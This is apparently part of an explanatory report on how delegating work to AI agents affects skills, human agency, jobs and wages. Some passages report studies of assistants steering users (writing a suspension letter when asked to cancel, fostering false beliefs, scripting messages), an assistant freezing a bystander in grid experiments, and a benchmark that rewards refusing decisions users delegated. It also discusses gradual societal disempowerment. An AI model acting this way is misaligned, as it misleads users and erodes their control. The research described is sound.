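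Practice would cost Mara's employer little. If she handled 20 of the 200 invoices by hand, each would cost $0.90 more than under the checked route, or $18 in total. If that kept her catching half of the agent's errors instead of a quarter, the company would save $1.50 on each of the other 180 invoices, or $270. The savings would exceed the $18 even if practice raised the share she catches by only two percentage points.

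But nobody has established how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the software, yet their detection rate fell. The Japanese doctors also kept working without it, and their detection rate did not fall. Practice may maintain the ability to do a task but not the motivation to look carefully when a machine usually helps.

The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws lessons from employers that are trying to raise productivity without lowering workers' skill. One lesson is to use AI to minimise drudgery, which many workers would welcome. But drudgery can also be practice. Matching delivery notes, for example, may be how a new buyer learns what a normal invoice looks like.

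Warning people about the risk is easy, but they may not know when it applies to them. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less. The programmers judged their learning better. Those with AI reported learning less than the others did, and some said they had been lazy. An employer should therefore test skill directly. The agent makes about 12 errors in a queue of 200, so Mara would catch roughly six if she caught half and three if she caught a quarter. Luck could easily produce that difference, and her employer wouldn't know how many errors she had missed. Planting 40 known errors over several months would give a clearer answer, because she would catch about 20 at the higher rate and about 10 at the lower.

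### Which skills are worth keeping

People have let many skills go without much regret. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, and most still use it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, hopes people will consider which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to outsource. Practice takes time, and there is less reason to do it as agents make fewer mistakes. If the agent's error rate fell from 6% to 1%, a perfect check would save only $1 per invoice, which is what the check costs. Mara could then stop checking ordinary invoices, and her skill at checking them would have little value to the company.

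This argument depends on the cost of a mistake. If an error cost $1,000, a check that caught half of the remaining errors would still save $5 per invoice. The argument also depends on somebody being able to take over if the agent fails or the vendor raises its price. Mara could probably relearn how to match an order to an invoice in a few days. Learning to recognise a supplier's odd behaviour may take years of dealing with suppliers, and she would have no time to relearn it when she had to take over.

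Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that students need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can handle fractions. Matching invoices may similarly prepare buyers to negotiate with suppliers or supervise the agent, so a company that hires fewer beginners to do it may later have fewer people who can do either. Nobody has shown that matching is the only way to learn those skills, though. A company could instead train new buyers on old invoices with known errors, which might teach them faster than a year of handling mostly correct ones.

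Mara and her employer may disagree about which skills she should keep. The company loses little if she forgets how to write complaint letters, because the agent writes them well, but she needs practice in disputes to get the promotion she wants. The company has a reason to offer less practice than she would choose, since it pays for the hours she spends practising and loses the skill if she leaves. The vendor, whose fees depend on the agent working without her, has even less reason to offer it.

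## What delegation does to human agency

Mara could lose agency while keeping all her skills. If the agent decides which suppliers to pay early and which to challenge, and nobody revisits those choices, her knowledge of the suppliers no longer affects how the company treats them.

*Human agency* is a person's capacity to form aims, decide, and shape what happens by acting. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides agency in general into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, so delegation can weaken one without weakening the others. If Mara sets the payment policy but never sees how suppliers react to it, she still has goals and makes decisions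 but no longer learns from the results.

### What agency is not

Losing a skill need not reduce agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they want with GPS. The loss matters when the person needed the skill to see what is going on, to judge it, or to act on what they value. A person can also have skill without agency. A buyer with excellent judgement but no authority over payments has little influence on them.

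Satisfaction is a poor guide too, because people can be content with an assistant that steers them. In the experiment where some users asked to cancel an investment and the assistant wrote a letter suspending it instead, those users felt no more steered than users whose assistant did what they asked.

Giving final approval doesn't guarantee agency either. Mara may be the one who presses "approve" but lack the time or information to do anything else. A task can rank high on the Human Agency Scale because it needs a person at every step, even if that person only carries out what the agent proposes.

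Suppose Mara decides that overcharges under $50 aren't worth her attention and leaves them to the agent. She knows roughly how it handles them, gets a monthly list, and can take the job back. Under the definition, her agency is intact, because the arrangement serves her aim and lasts only as long as she wants it to. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. But if Mara can't take the job back, perhaps because the vendor has removed the manual screen or nobody remembers how to do the work, then she has used her agency in a way that left her with less of it.

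In the other case, every payment needs Mara's approval and she approves them all without reading them. She has the formal authority, but she isn't shaping the payments, because they would be the same if her aims were different. Whether she still has the capacity to shape them depends on why she doesn't read the requests. If she is bored, she could start reading them tomorrow. If her employer sends her 400 an hour, she can't, and she may take the blame for payments she had no real chance to stop.

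Sharma and colleagues would judge this second case by its outcome. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions, including those others take on their behalf, go against their values. If the agent happened to pay what Mara would have chosen, she would not be disempowered in this sense. But she would be relying on luck, since she wouldn't notice if an update changed the agent's behaviour. For delegated work, it is therefore more useful to protect the capacity, although outcomes are easier to observe.

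### Scoring how assistants behave

HumanAgencyBench scores AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour that Sturgeon and colleagues expect to support human agency, but it doesn't measure people's agency directly. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate requests and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar requests, and took one from each group, which gave 3,000 tests across the six behaviours. OpenAI's o3 then marked every reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. When a student asks for guidance without the solution, for example, a reply loses seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

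| Behaviour | Situation in the test | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The request lacks a crucial detail | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | The user holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that costs them money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A long paragraph contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | The user asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
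| Encourage learning | A student wants help without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a relationship, for example as a romantic partner | 33.0% |

No developer's models scored highest on every measure. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. On leaving important decisions to the user, they scored 59.5% and xAI's scored 17.8%. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. On asking clarifying questions, four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81%, while twelve older ones scored below 10%. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the individual scores are out of date, but such large differences between models are a reason to test each new release.

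Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people judge 900 of the replies. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's marks agreed with the people's average at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. Some people may have judged carelessly, but people may also disagree about what supports agency.

In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests on important decisions, a simulated user explicitly asks the assistant to decide and gives a reason, such as stress. The assistant scores well by declining, because the researchers assume that people shouldn't rely on current chatbots for such decisions after a single message. Declining is sensible when someone is about to quit a job, but this scoring also rewards an assistant for refusing to make a decision that the user has freely chosen to delegate. The researchers warn against using the scores as a leaderboard or a training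 target. Each test is also a single message, so the benchmark can't show whether anyone ended up with more influence over their life.

### Disempowering patterns in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied real users instead. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. A small model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

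- *Reality distortion*: the assistant may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives are secretly watching them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- *Action distortion*: the assistant takes over personal decisions or actions, for example by scripting romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

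Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion was the most common kind of disempowerment potential at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level. This may be partly because a severe rating required the user to outsource many decisions in different areas of life, which is rarely visible in a single conversation. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software. At the measured rate, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for reality distortion.

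Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual rather than potential harm. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message written by Claude and then told it "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

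Users often liked the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on a distorted value judgement or taken an action they regretted. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings are therefore not a reliable way to detect when a conversation has misled a user.

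This matters for training, because developers use models of human preferences to decide which replies to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, using it to select the best of up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of selected replies that were disempowering changed little as the number of options grew, so training with this model would probably not remove the problem.

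The study doesn't compare AI assistants with people. Friends also take sides in a break-up and tell people what to text, and nobody knows how often this leads to regret. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who leaves ratings. We also can't infer much about Mara's office from the low rates, because an agent that settles the items in her queue without consulting her doesn't produce a conversation in which she asks what to do, accepts the answer and later regrets it.

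### Empowerment as a measure

A third approach asks how much a person's actions change what happens next. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, the maximum mutual information between a person's actions A and a later state S′:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

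Suppose Mara can pay an overcharge, dispute it, split the difference or return the goods, and each choice reliably leads to a different outcome. Her empowerment is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent's screen offers only "pay" and "dispute", her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the agent also misreads one click in ten, her empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the agent pays no matter what she clicks, it is zero. Her employer could check for that last problem by having her reject a few harmless test payments and seeing whether the agent makes them anyway.

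Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures the influence Mara could have. *Effective empowerment* measures the influence she has given how she actually behaves. If she approves everything unread, she still has 1 bit of empowerment, because a rejection would stop the payment. But her effective empowerment is zero, because her click is always the same and so carries no information about what will happen.

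This captures the difference between having influence and using it. But the Mara who sensibly leaves small overcharges to the agent also does the same thing every time, so her effective empowerment over them is zero as well. Neither version of the measure distinguishes her from the Mara who doesn't read, because the formula doesn't include what a person knows or wants. It also doesn't include how much the outcomes matter, so a choice between four typefaces for the complaint letter is worth 2 bits too.

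### Training an assistant to raise empowerment

Empowerment doesn't depend on what people want, which is also why it appeals to developers. An assistant in an assistance game has to infer the person's goal and can get it wrong, whereas one that raises empowerment could move a box out of a corridor without knowing where the person is heading.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, turned this idea into a training method. They use effective empowerment, since the maximum is hard to compute in complicated settings. The method repeats four steps:

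1. A simulated person and the assistant act together, and the computer records what they do and what follows.
2. Neural networks learn which later states tend to follow which situations. One network sees the person's latest action and another does not.
3. The gap between their scores estimates how much the person's action changed the future.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to make that gap large, both now and in later steps.

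Apart from a constant, the reward in the third step is

log [ P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation) ]

If disputing an overcharge raised the probability of a refund from 0.2 to 0.8, that refund would count for log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The first experiments used a grid on which a simulated person walks to a goal while the assistant moves blocks. With two blocks, the method did about as well as an older empowerment method called AvE, though it learned more slowly. On the harder versions, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The next experiments used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

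| Kitchen | New method | Infers the person's goal | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. But the goal-inferring assistant did no better than random in two of the three, so the comparison provides little evidence about good goal inference, such as AssistanceZero's in Minecraft. No real people took part. In one episode, a pot was nearly full, but the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in a different, empty pot and then added another onion there. It was following the person's lead, which increases the person's influence but may make the soup take longer than necessary.

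Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and the person's own goals. With a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward the person achieves, β is how reliably they act on their goals, and e is about 2.718. Raising E therefore raises a minimum for J. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Mara's are not, because she will never want to pay a fraudster, and an assistant that kept this option open for her would be no help.

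### The version for language models

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. When a programmer writes routine code that anyone could predict, their typing carries little information about what the program will become. The assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The training method, called Empower, works as follows:

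1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable the text after the cut is, given the text before it.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. Their combined probability is 0.91, so the assistant learns to write them. If the fourth piece has a probability of 0.4, the combined probability drops to 0.36, so the stretch ends before the fourth piece. In a complaint letter, the assistant might fill in the invoice number and the agreed price, then leave Mara to write what she wants the supplier to do.

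The method needs only text, not ratings from people. The researchers trained assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others, with a larger language model playing the programmer. When Google's Gemma model played that role, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B helped it solve 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. The gain depended on the models. With a different simulated programmer, an assistant based on Qwen3-8B raised the success rate only from 19.8% to 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

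Eighteen people then worked on a problem for 25 minutes without help and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was a model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for real use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
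| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People may simply have liked seeing fewer and shorter suggestions. The study measured whether they enjoyed and used the assistant, which is closer to satisfaction than to agency. The researchers also set the threshold at about 6%, compared with 80% in the simulations, so this assistant had learned to continue through much less predictable text.

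A deeper difficulty is that a predictable choice can still matter. Mara has approved every two per cent overcharge for a year, so a model trained on her records would find the next approval easy to predict. An assistant that took over predictable actions would make the payment for her, and she would lose the chance to change her mind. The method avoids guessing her goal, but it still decides for her based on her habits. It can also make the reverse error and leave her to write text that is hard to predict but unimportant, as when a programmer names a variable.

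### More options are not always better

People often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children. Contracts also work because they remove options. If Mara commits to one supplier for a year in exchange for a lower price, she will have fewer options next month, and an assistant that only maximised her empowerment would advise against signing.

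A defender of empowerment could count the money Mara saves as a source of later options, but then the answer depends on how far ahead the assistant looks and which later states it treats as different. Whoever chooses these needs a view about what matters to her. Empowerment therefore seems more useful as a warning sign than as a complete objective. A sudden fall in what Mara can influence is a reason to ask whether she intended it.

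Myers and colleagues also ask whose empowerment an assistant should maximise. Their method works for any chosen person, and someone could reverse the sign of the objective to train an assistant to reduce a political opponent's influence.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Other people can lose influence without anyone intending it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to plan their own work. They call this *bystander disempowerment* and measure it as

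D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The researchers generated 400 grid worlds, each five squares by five. In each world, a user and a bystander walk to separate goals, and boxes can block their way. The researchers trained each assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither aim gave any weight to the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 worlds in each row.

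| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The aim made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large one in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's future influence, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

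Some of the harm came from inaction. In one world, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal.

These percentages count any loss, however small, and they depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that moves boxes at random. Such an assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so comparing the trained assistant with no assistant might give lower rates. The grids are also far simpler than an office. Still, the results show that harm to bystanders isn't inevitable, since it depended heavily on the assistant's objective.

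One remedy is to have the assistant maximise both people's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tried with equal weights. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 worlds where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Someone must therefore decide how much of the user's benefit to give up, and the assistant must know what each bystander is able to do. For Mara's agent, rules about its duties to suppliers would probably be easier to apply than a sum of everyone's empowerment.

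### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their scenario, no AI system has to seize power. People lose influence because the institutions around them gradually stop needing them. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work that people do, including work that shapes culture.
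2. Organisations that use AI outcompete those that rely on people, so people lose their roles.
3. People steer the economy and culture largely through those roles, and institutions serve people partly because they depend on them.
4. As people lose their roles, they become less able to keep these institutions in line with human values.
5. The loss may be permanent, because people need influence to win influence back.

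The claim that AI will be able to do most human work is a forecast. Agents still fail at much of that work, including most projects in the Center for AI Safety's remote-work test. But their success rate on that test has risen quickly, so today's failures are weak evidence against the forecast.

Competition may not remove people everywhere. A law can require a human judge, and some customers will pay to deal with a person. But such a law may protect only the judge's position, since a judge who signs whatever the software drafts has no more influence than Mara does when she approves payments without reading them.

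The link between work and influence is easier to dispute. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for, and retired people vote. If people keep their property and their votes, they might direct an economy run by AI in the same way. But owners and voters depend on others to tell them what is happening and to carry out their decisions. People now do both jobs, and some object, leak documents or resign when they think an order is wrong. If agents did both, voters could end up with only formal authority over choices they no longer understand.

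Loyal agents might prevent this by advocating for each person's aims. That depends on whether AI developers can build such agents, and on who has them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that loyalty to individuals would not be enough, because an agent can serve its user well and still leave others with less influence. People who could afford more agents, or more capable ones, would also gain influence over everyone else.

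A slow loss at least gives people time to notice and respond, but the evidence from Claude.ai is mixed on whether they would. Users who regretted an action rated their conversations poorly, so people do recognise some losses afterwards. But users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied, and people can't resist a loss they don't notice. Noticing may not be enough if any company that acted alone would fall behind its competitors. A rule binding all companies would remove that obstacle, but people have to adopt it while they still have the influence to do so.

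Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, add an earlier stage to this account. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects the AI's values more than the person's, the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. The society-wide loss could also happen without this stage, if people saw their situation accurately and acted on their own values but fewer and fewer of their actions had any effect.

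Rates of disempowering chats can't confirm or refute an argument about institutions. It would be more relevant to know whether organisations that delegate heavily still change course when the people in them object. Mara's employer could start by counting how many of her objections last year changed what the company paid.

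## What delegation does to jobs and wages

Mara can object to a payment only while the company still employs her. Routing cut the time she spends on 200 invoices from almost 17 hours to a little over three. Her employer could have her spend the saved time renegotiating contracts, or it could lay off a colleague and give Mara that colleague's queue too. The choice depends partly on what the agent can do and partly on how much more work the company wants done once the work costs less.

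### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists often study this question with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks. A firm gives each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo describe three ways in which technology changes the demand for labour:

- *Displacement*: machines take over tasks that people used to do, so each unit of output needs less labour.
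- The *productivity effect*: output gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- *New tasks*: technology creates work that didn't exist before and that people do better than machines.

Firms' total wage bill equals the value of their output times labour's share of it. Displacement lowers labour's share, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises the value of output. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement and new tasks almost cancelled each other out in the United States from 1947 to 1987. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.7% a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.35%. They inferred these figures from each industry's labour share, without observing the tasks.

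Suppose a service costs 100 per unit, all of it labour. Agents then take over 40% of the labour at a tenth of its cost. The unit cost falls to 60 + 4 = 64, and each unit needs only 60% as much labour as before. What happens to employment depends on the *elasticity of demand*, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in line with the cost,

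employment = 100 × 0.60 × 0.64^(−ε)

where 100 is employment before the change.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold (100 before) | Employment (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 75 |
| 1 | 156 | 94 |
| 1.5 | 195 | 117 |

Employment falls by 25% at an elasticity of 0.5, is unchanged at just under 1.15, and rises by about 17% at 1.5. Invoice processing probably belongs near the top of the table, since companies don't order more parts because invoices are cheaper to process. Software may belong further down, because many firms want more programs than they can afford.

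The result also depends on who keeps the savings. If the firm passes on only half of them, the price falls to 82, and employment falls by 19% even at an elasticity of 1.5. The agents' cost matters too. If they cost 90% as much as the labour they replace, the unit cost falls only to 96, and employment falls by 36% at the same elasticity. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term *so-so technologies* for machines that are just good enough to replace people but save too little to create much demand elsewhere. A much cheaper agent that took over the same tasks would be better for the remaining workers, but in practice it would probably take over more tasks.

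Nobody knows how large the productivity effect of AI will be. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade, based on the time Claude appeared to save on different tasks. The estimate falls to 1.2 points after accounting for tasks on which Claude failed, and to 0.8 when the calculation also assumes that tasks within a job depend on one another, so that the ones AI speeds up least hold back the rest. All three estimates are based on how people used the models available in November 2025.

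### Why wages can move differently from employment

Even if demand grows enough for firms to want 17% more workers, wages won't necessarily rise. If almost anyone can do the work left to people, firms can hire at the old wage. If that work takes a scarce skill, firms can't find enough people, so wages rise and employment grows by less than 17%.

David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes. If it takes the easy ones, the remaining job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it takes the hard ones, more people can do the job and pay falls, even if employment grows. Anthropic applied this reasoning to the tasks it sees people give Claude. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep contract negotiation, which suggests fewer jobs at higher pay. Travel agents would lose trip planning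 but keep ticket printing, which suggests more jobs at lower pay. Anthropic measured expertise by years of schooling, so it rated an electrician's wiring of a circuit breaker as low-skilled, which Autor and Thompson would not.

Anthropic also cites Gans and Goldfarb, who argue that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because the tasks that still need a person become more valuable. This holds only until a machine can do the whole job. Mara might earn more while she is the only one who can settle disputes with suppliers, and then lose that advantage when an agent learns to settle them.

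Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. A team of six senior buyers on $50 an hour and four juniors on $30 averages $42. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $45, and a researcher studying average wages might conclude that AI had made buyers better off.

Wages, jobs and profits can move differently across a whole economy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a working paper in which Korinek, Charles Jones and others model AI's effects in the United States up to 2030. The table shows changes relative to an economy without AI, in which labour's share of income is 60%.

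| Scenario | GDP | Pay in office and professional work | Pay in manual and interpersonal work | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | +8.3% | −0.3% | +5.9% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | −11.5% | +33.6% | 45.2% |

Total wages are GDP multiplied by labour's share. In the extreme scenario, that is 1.324 × 45.2 = 59.8, compared with 60 without AI. Workers as a group would earn about as much as before in an economy a third larger, and almost all of the gain would go to the owners of capital. Unemployment would reach 11.9%. In a third, modest scenario, it would rise only from 3.8% to 3.9%. The economists present these as scenarios to compare, not as forecasts, and the results depend on their assumptions about how much work AI takes over.

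### What usage data measure

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers some of the most detailed public data on automation and augmentation. Claude sorts a sample of conversations into five types. Two count as automation: *directive* conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and *feedback loops*, in which the user reports results such as error messages back to Claude. The other three count as augmentation: working on something with Claude over several rounds, asking for an explanation, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

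| Where and when | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| Claude.ai, August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| Businesses' own software, August 2025 | 77% | 12% |

Businesses connect their software to Claude through an *API*, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. These requests often run without anyone watching, which helps explain why Anthropic found a much higher automation share there. By February 2026, the augmentation share on Claude.ai had edged up to 53%, according to PPC Land. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a sharp fall in automation through the API that month. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the Index classifies workflows, so it does not necessarily mean that businesses took work back from Claude. By then, much of the traffic also came from Claude Code, which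 splits a programming job into many small requests that the Index labels separately.

Anthropic's next report, which covers spring 2026, gives no new overall split, but it shows that delegation depends heavily on the product. When people had Claude write a blog post or article, the median conversation in Anthropic's chat and office products took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single request.

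The automation share is a share of conversations, not a forecast of job losses. Translating one email counts as much as a day's programming. Automating a task also may not replace anyone's work. One dental practice uses an agent to answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail, and no receptionist lost hours as a result. Augmentation, however, can eliminate jobs. If an agent's advice lets each buyer handle twice as many disputes and the number of disputes stays the same, the company needs half as many buyers to handle them. In the task model, the effect on jobs depends on demand as well as on how the work gets done, and transcripts contain no information about demand.

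The share of a job's tasks that AI covers can be misleading in the same way. Claude does only two of the nine tasks that the US government's catalogue lists for data entry workers, but one of them is entering data, which takes up most of their day.

Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to a survey and found that those who delegated the largest share of their AI use were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. However, people who already like AI may delegate more, and someone who benefits from an agent this year can still lose their job to it later. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

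### What has happened to employment so far

Their worry about junior colleagues fits the best-known study of jobs and AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of US workers and ranked occupations by *exposure*, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do. In the first version of the study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than cutting pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where the Economic Index shows mostly automation, which suggests that the split is somewhat informative for comparing occupations, even though the overall share predicts little.

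AI's effect is hard to isolate because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 coincided with other changes that hurt programmers, whose work is highly exposed to AI. Interest rates had risen steeply, technology firms were ending a hiring boom, and a change in US tax law had made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits all of a firm's staff equally, such as a general hiring freeze, but not of anything that hits junior programmers in particular. The pattern persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, which makes the alternative explanations less convincing but doesn't rule them out. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the chatbots of early 2023 could do little of a junior employee's job.

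A March 2026 study by Anthropic found a similar but weaker signal. People Matters reports that unemployment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI had moved together since 2022, but 22- to 25-year-olds were about 14% less likely to find a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. Some of them may have stayed in education or chosen another career.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The study found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This evidence is stronger than most because the researchers knew who used AI, rather than inferring it from job titles. But the surveys date from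 2023 and 2024, when the average user saved only about 3% of their working time. A saving that small gives employers little reason to change pay or hiring, and it is weak evidence about the effects of agents that finish whole tasks.

The newest evidence comes from companies that use agents heavily. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 US businesses that use Claude. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* gives the counts:

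| Because of AI, the company … | Companies |
|---|---|
| hired fewer people than it otherwise would have | about two thirds |
| hired more people, mostly to introduce and support AI | 10 |
| cut back on outside contractors | 9 |
| pushed out staff who refused to use it | 5 |
| eliminated a role and cost someone their job | 2 |

If this pattern is common, ordinary statistics will miss much of the effect. No one is laid off when a company simply doesn't advertise a job. US employment figures also exclude foreign contractors, and one financial firm dropped well over a hundred of them, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). But the companies were all Anthropic's customers, and the economists did not choose them at random. Any estimate of how many more people the companies would have employed without AI is also a guess. Six AI startups estimated that they would need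 four times as many staff without AI, but a startup with those costs might never have found investors.

Anthropic has also studied its own hiring. Juniors' share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Anthropic was growing fast, so it may not have hired fewer juniors. For example, 27 juniors would be 27% of 100 hires but only 9% of 300. However, around a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) add that managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical knowledge. That makes it harder for beginners to get hired, and therefore to get trained on the job.

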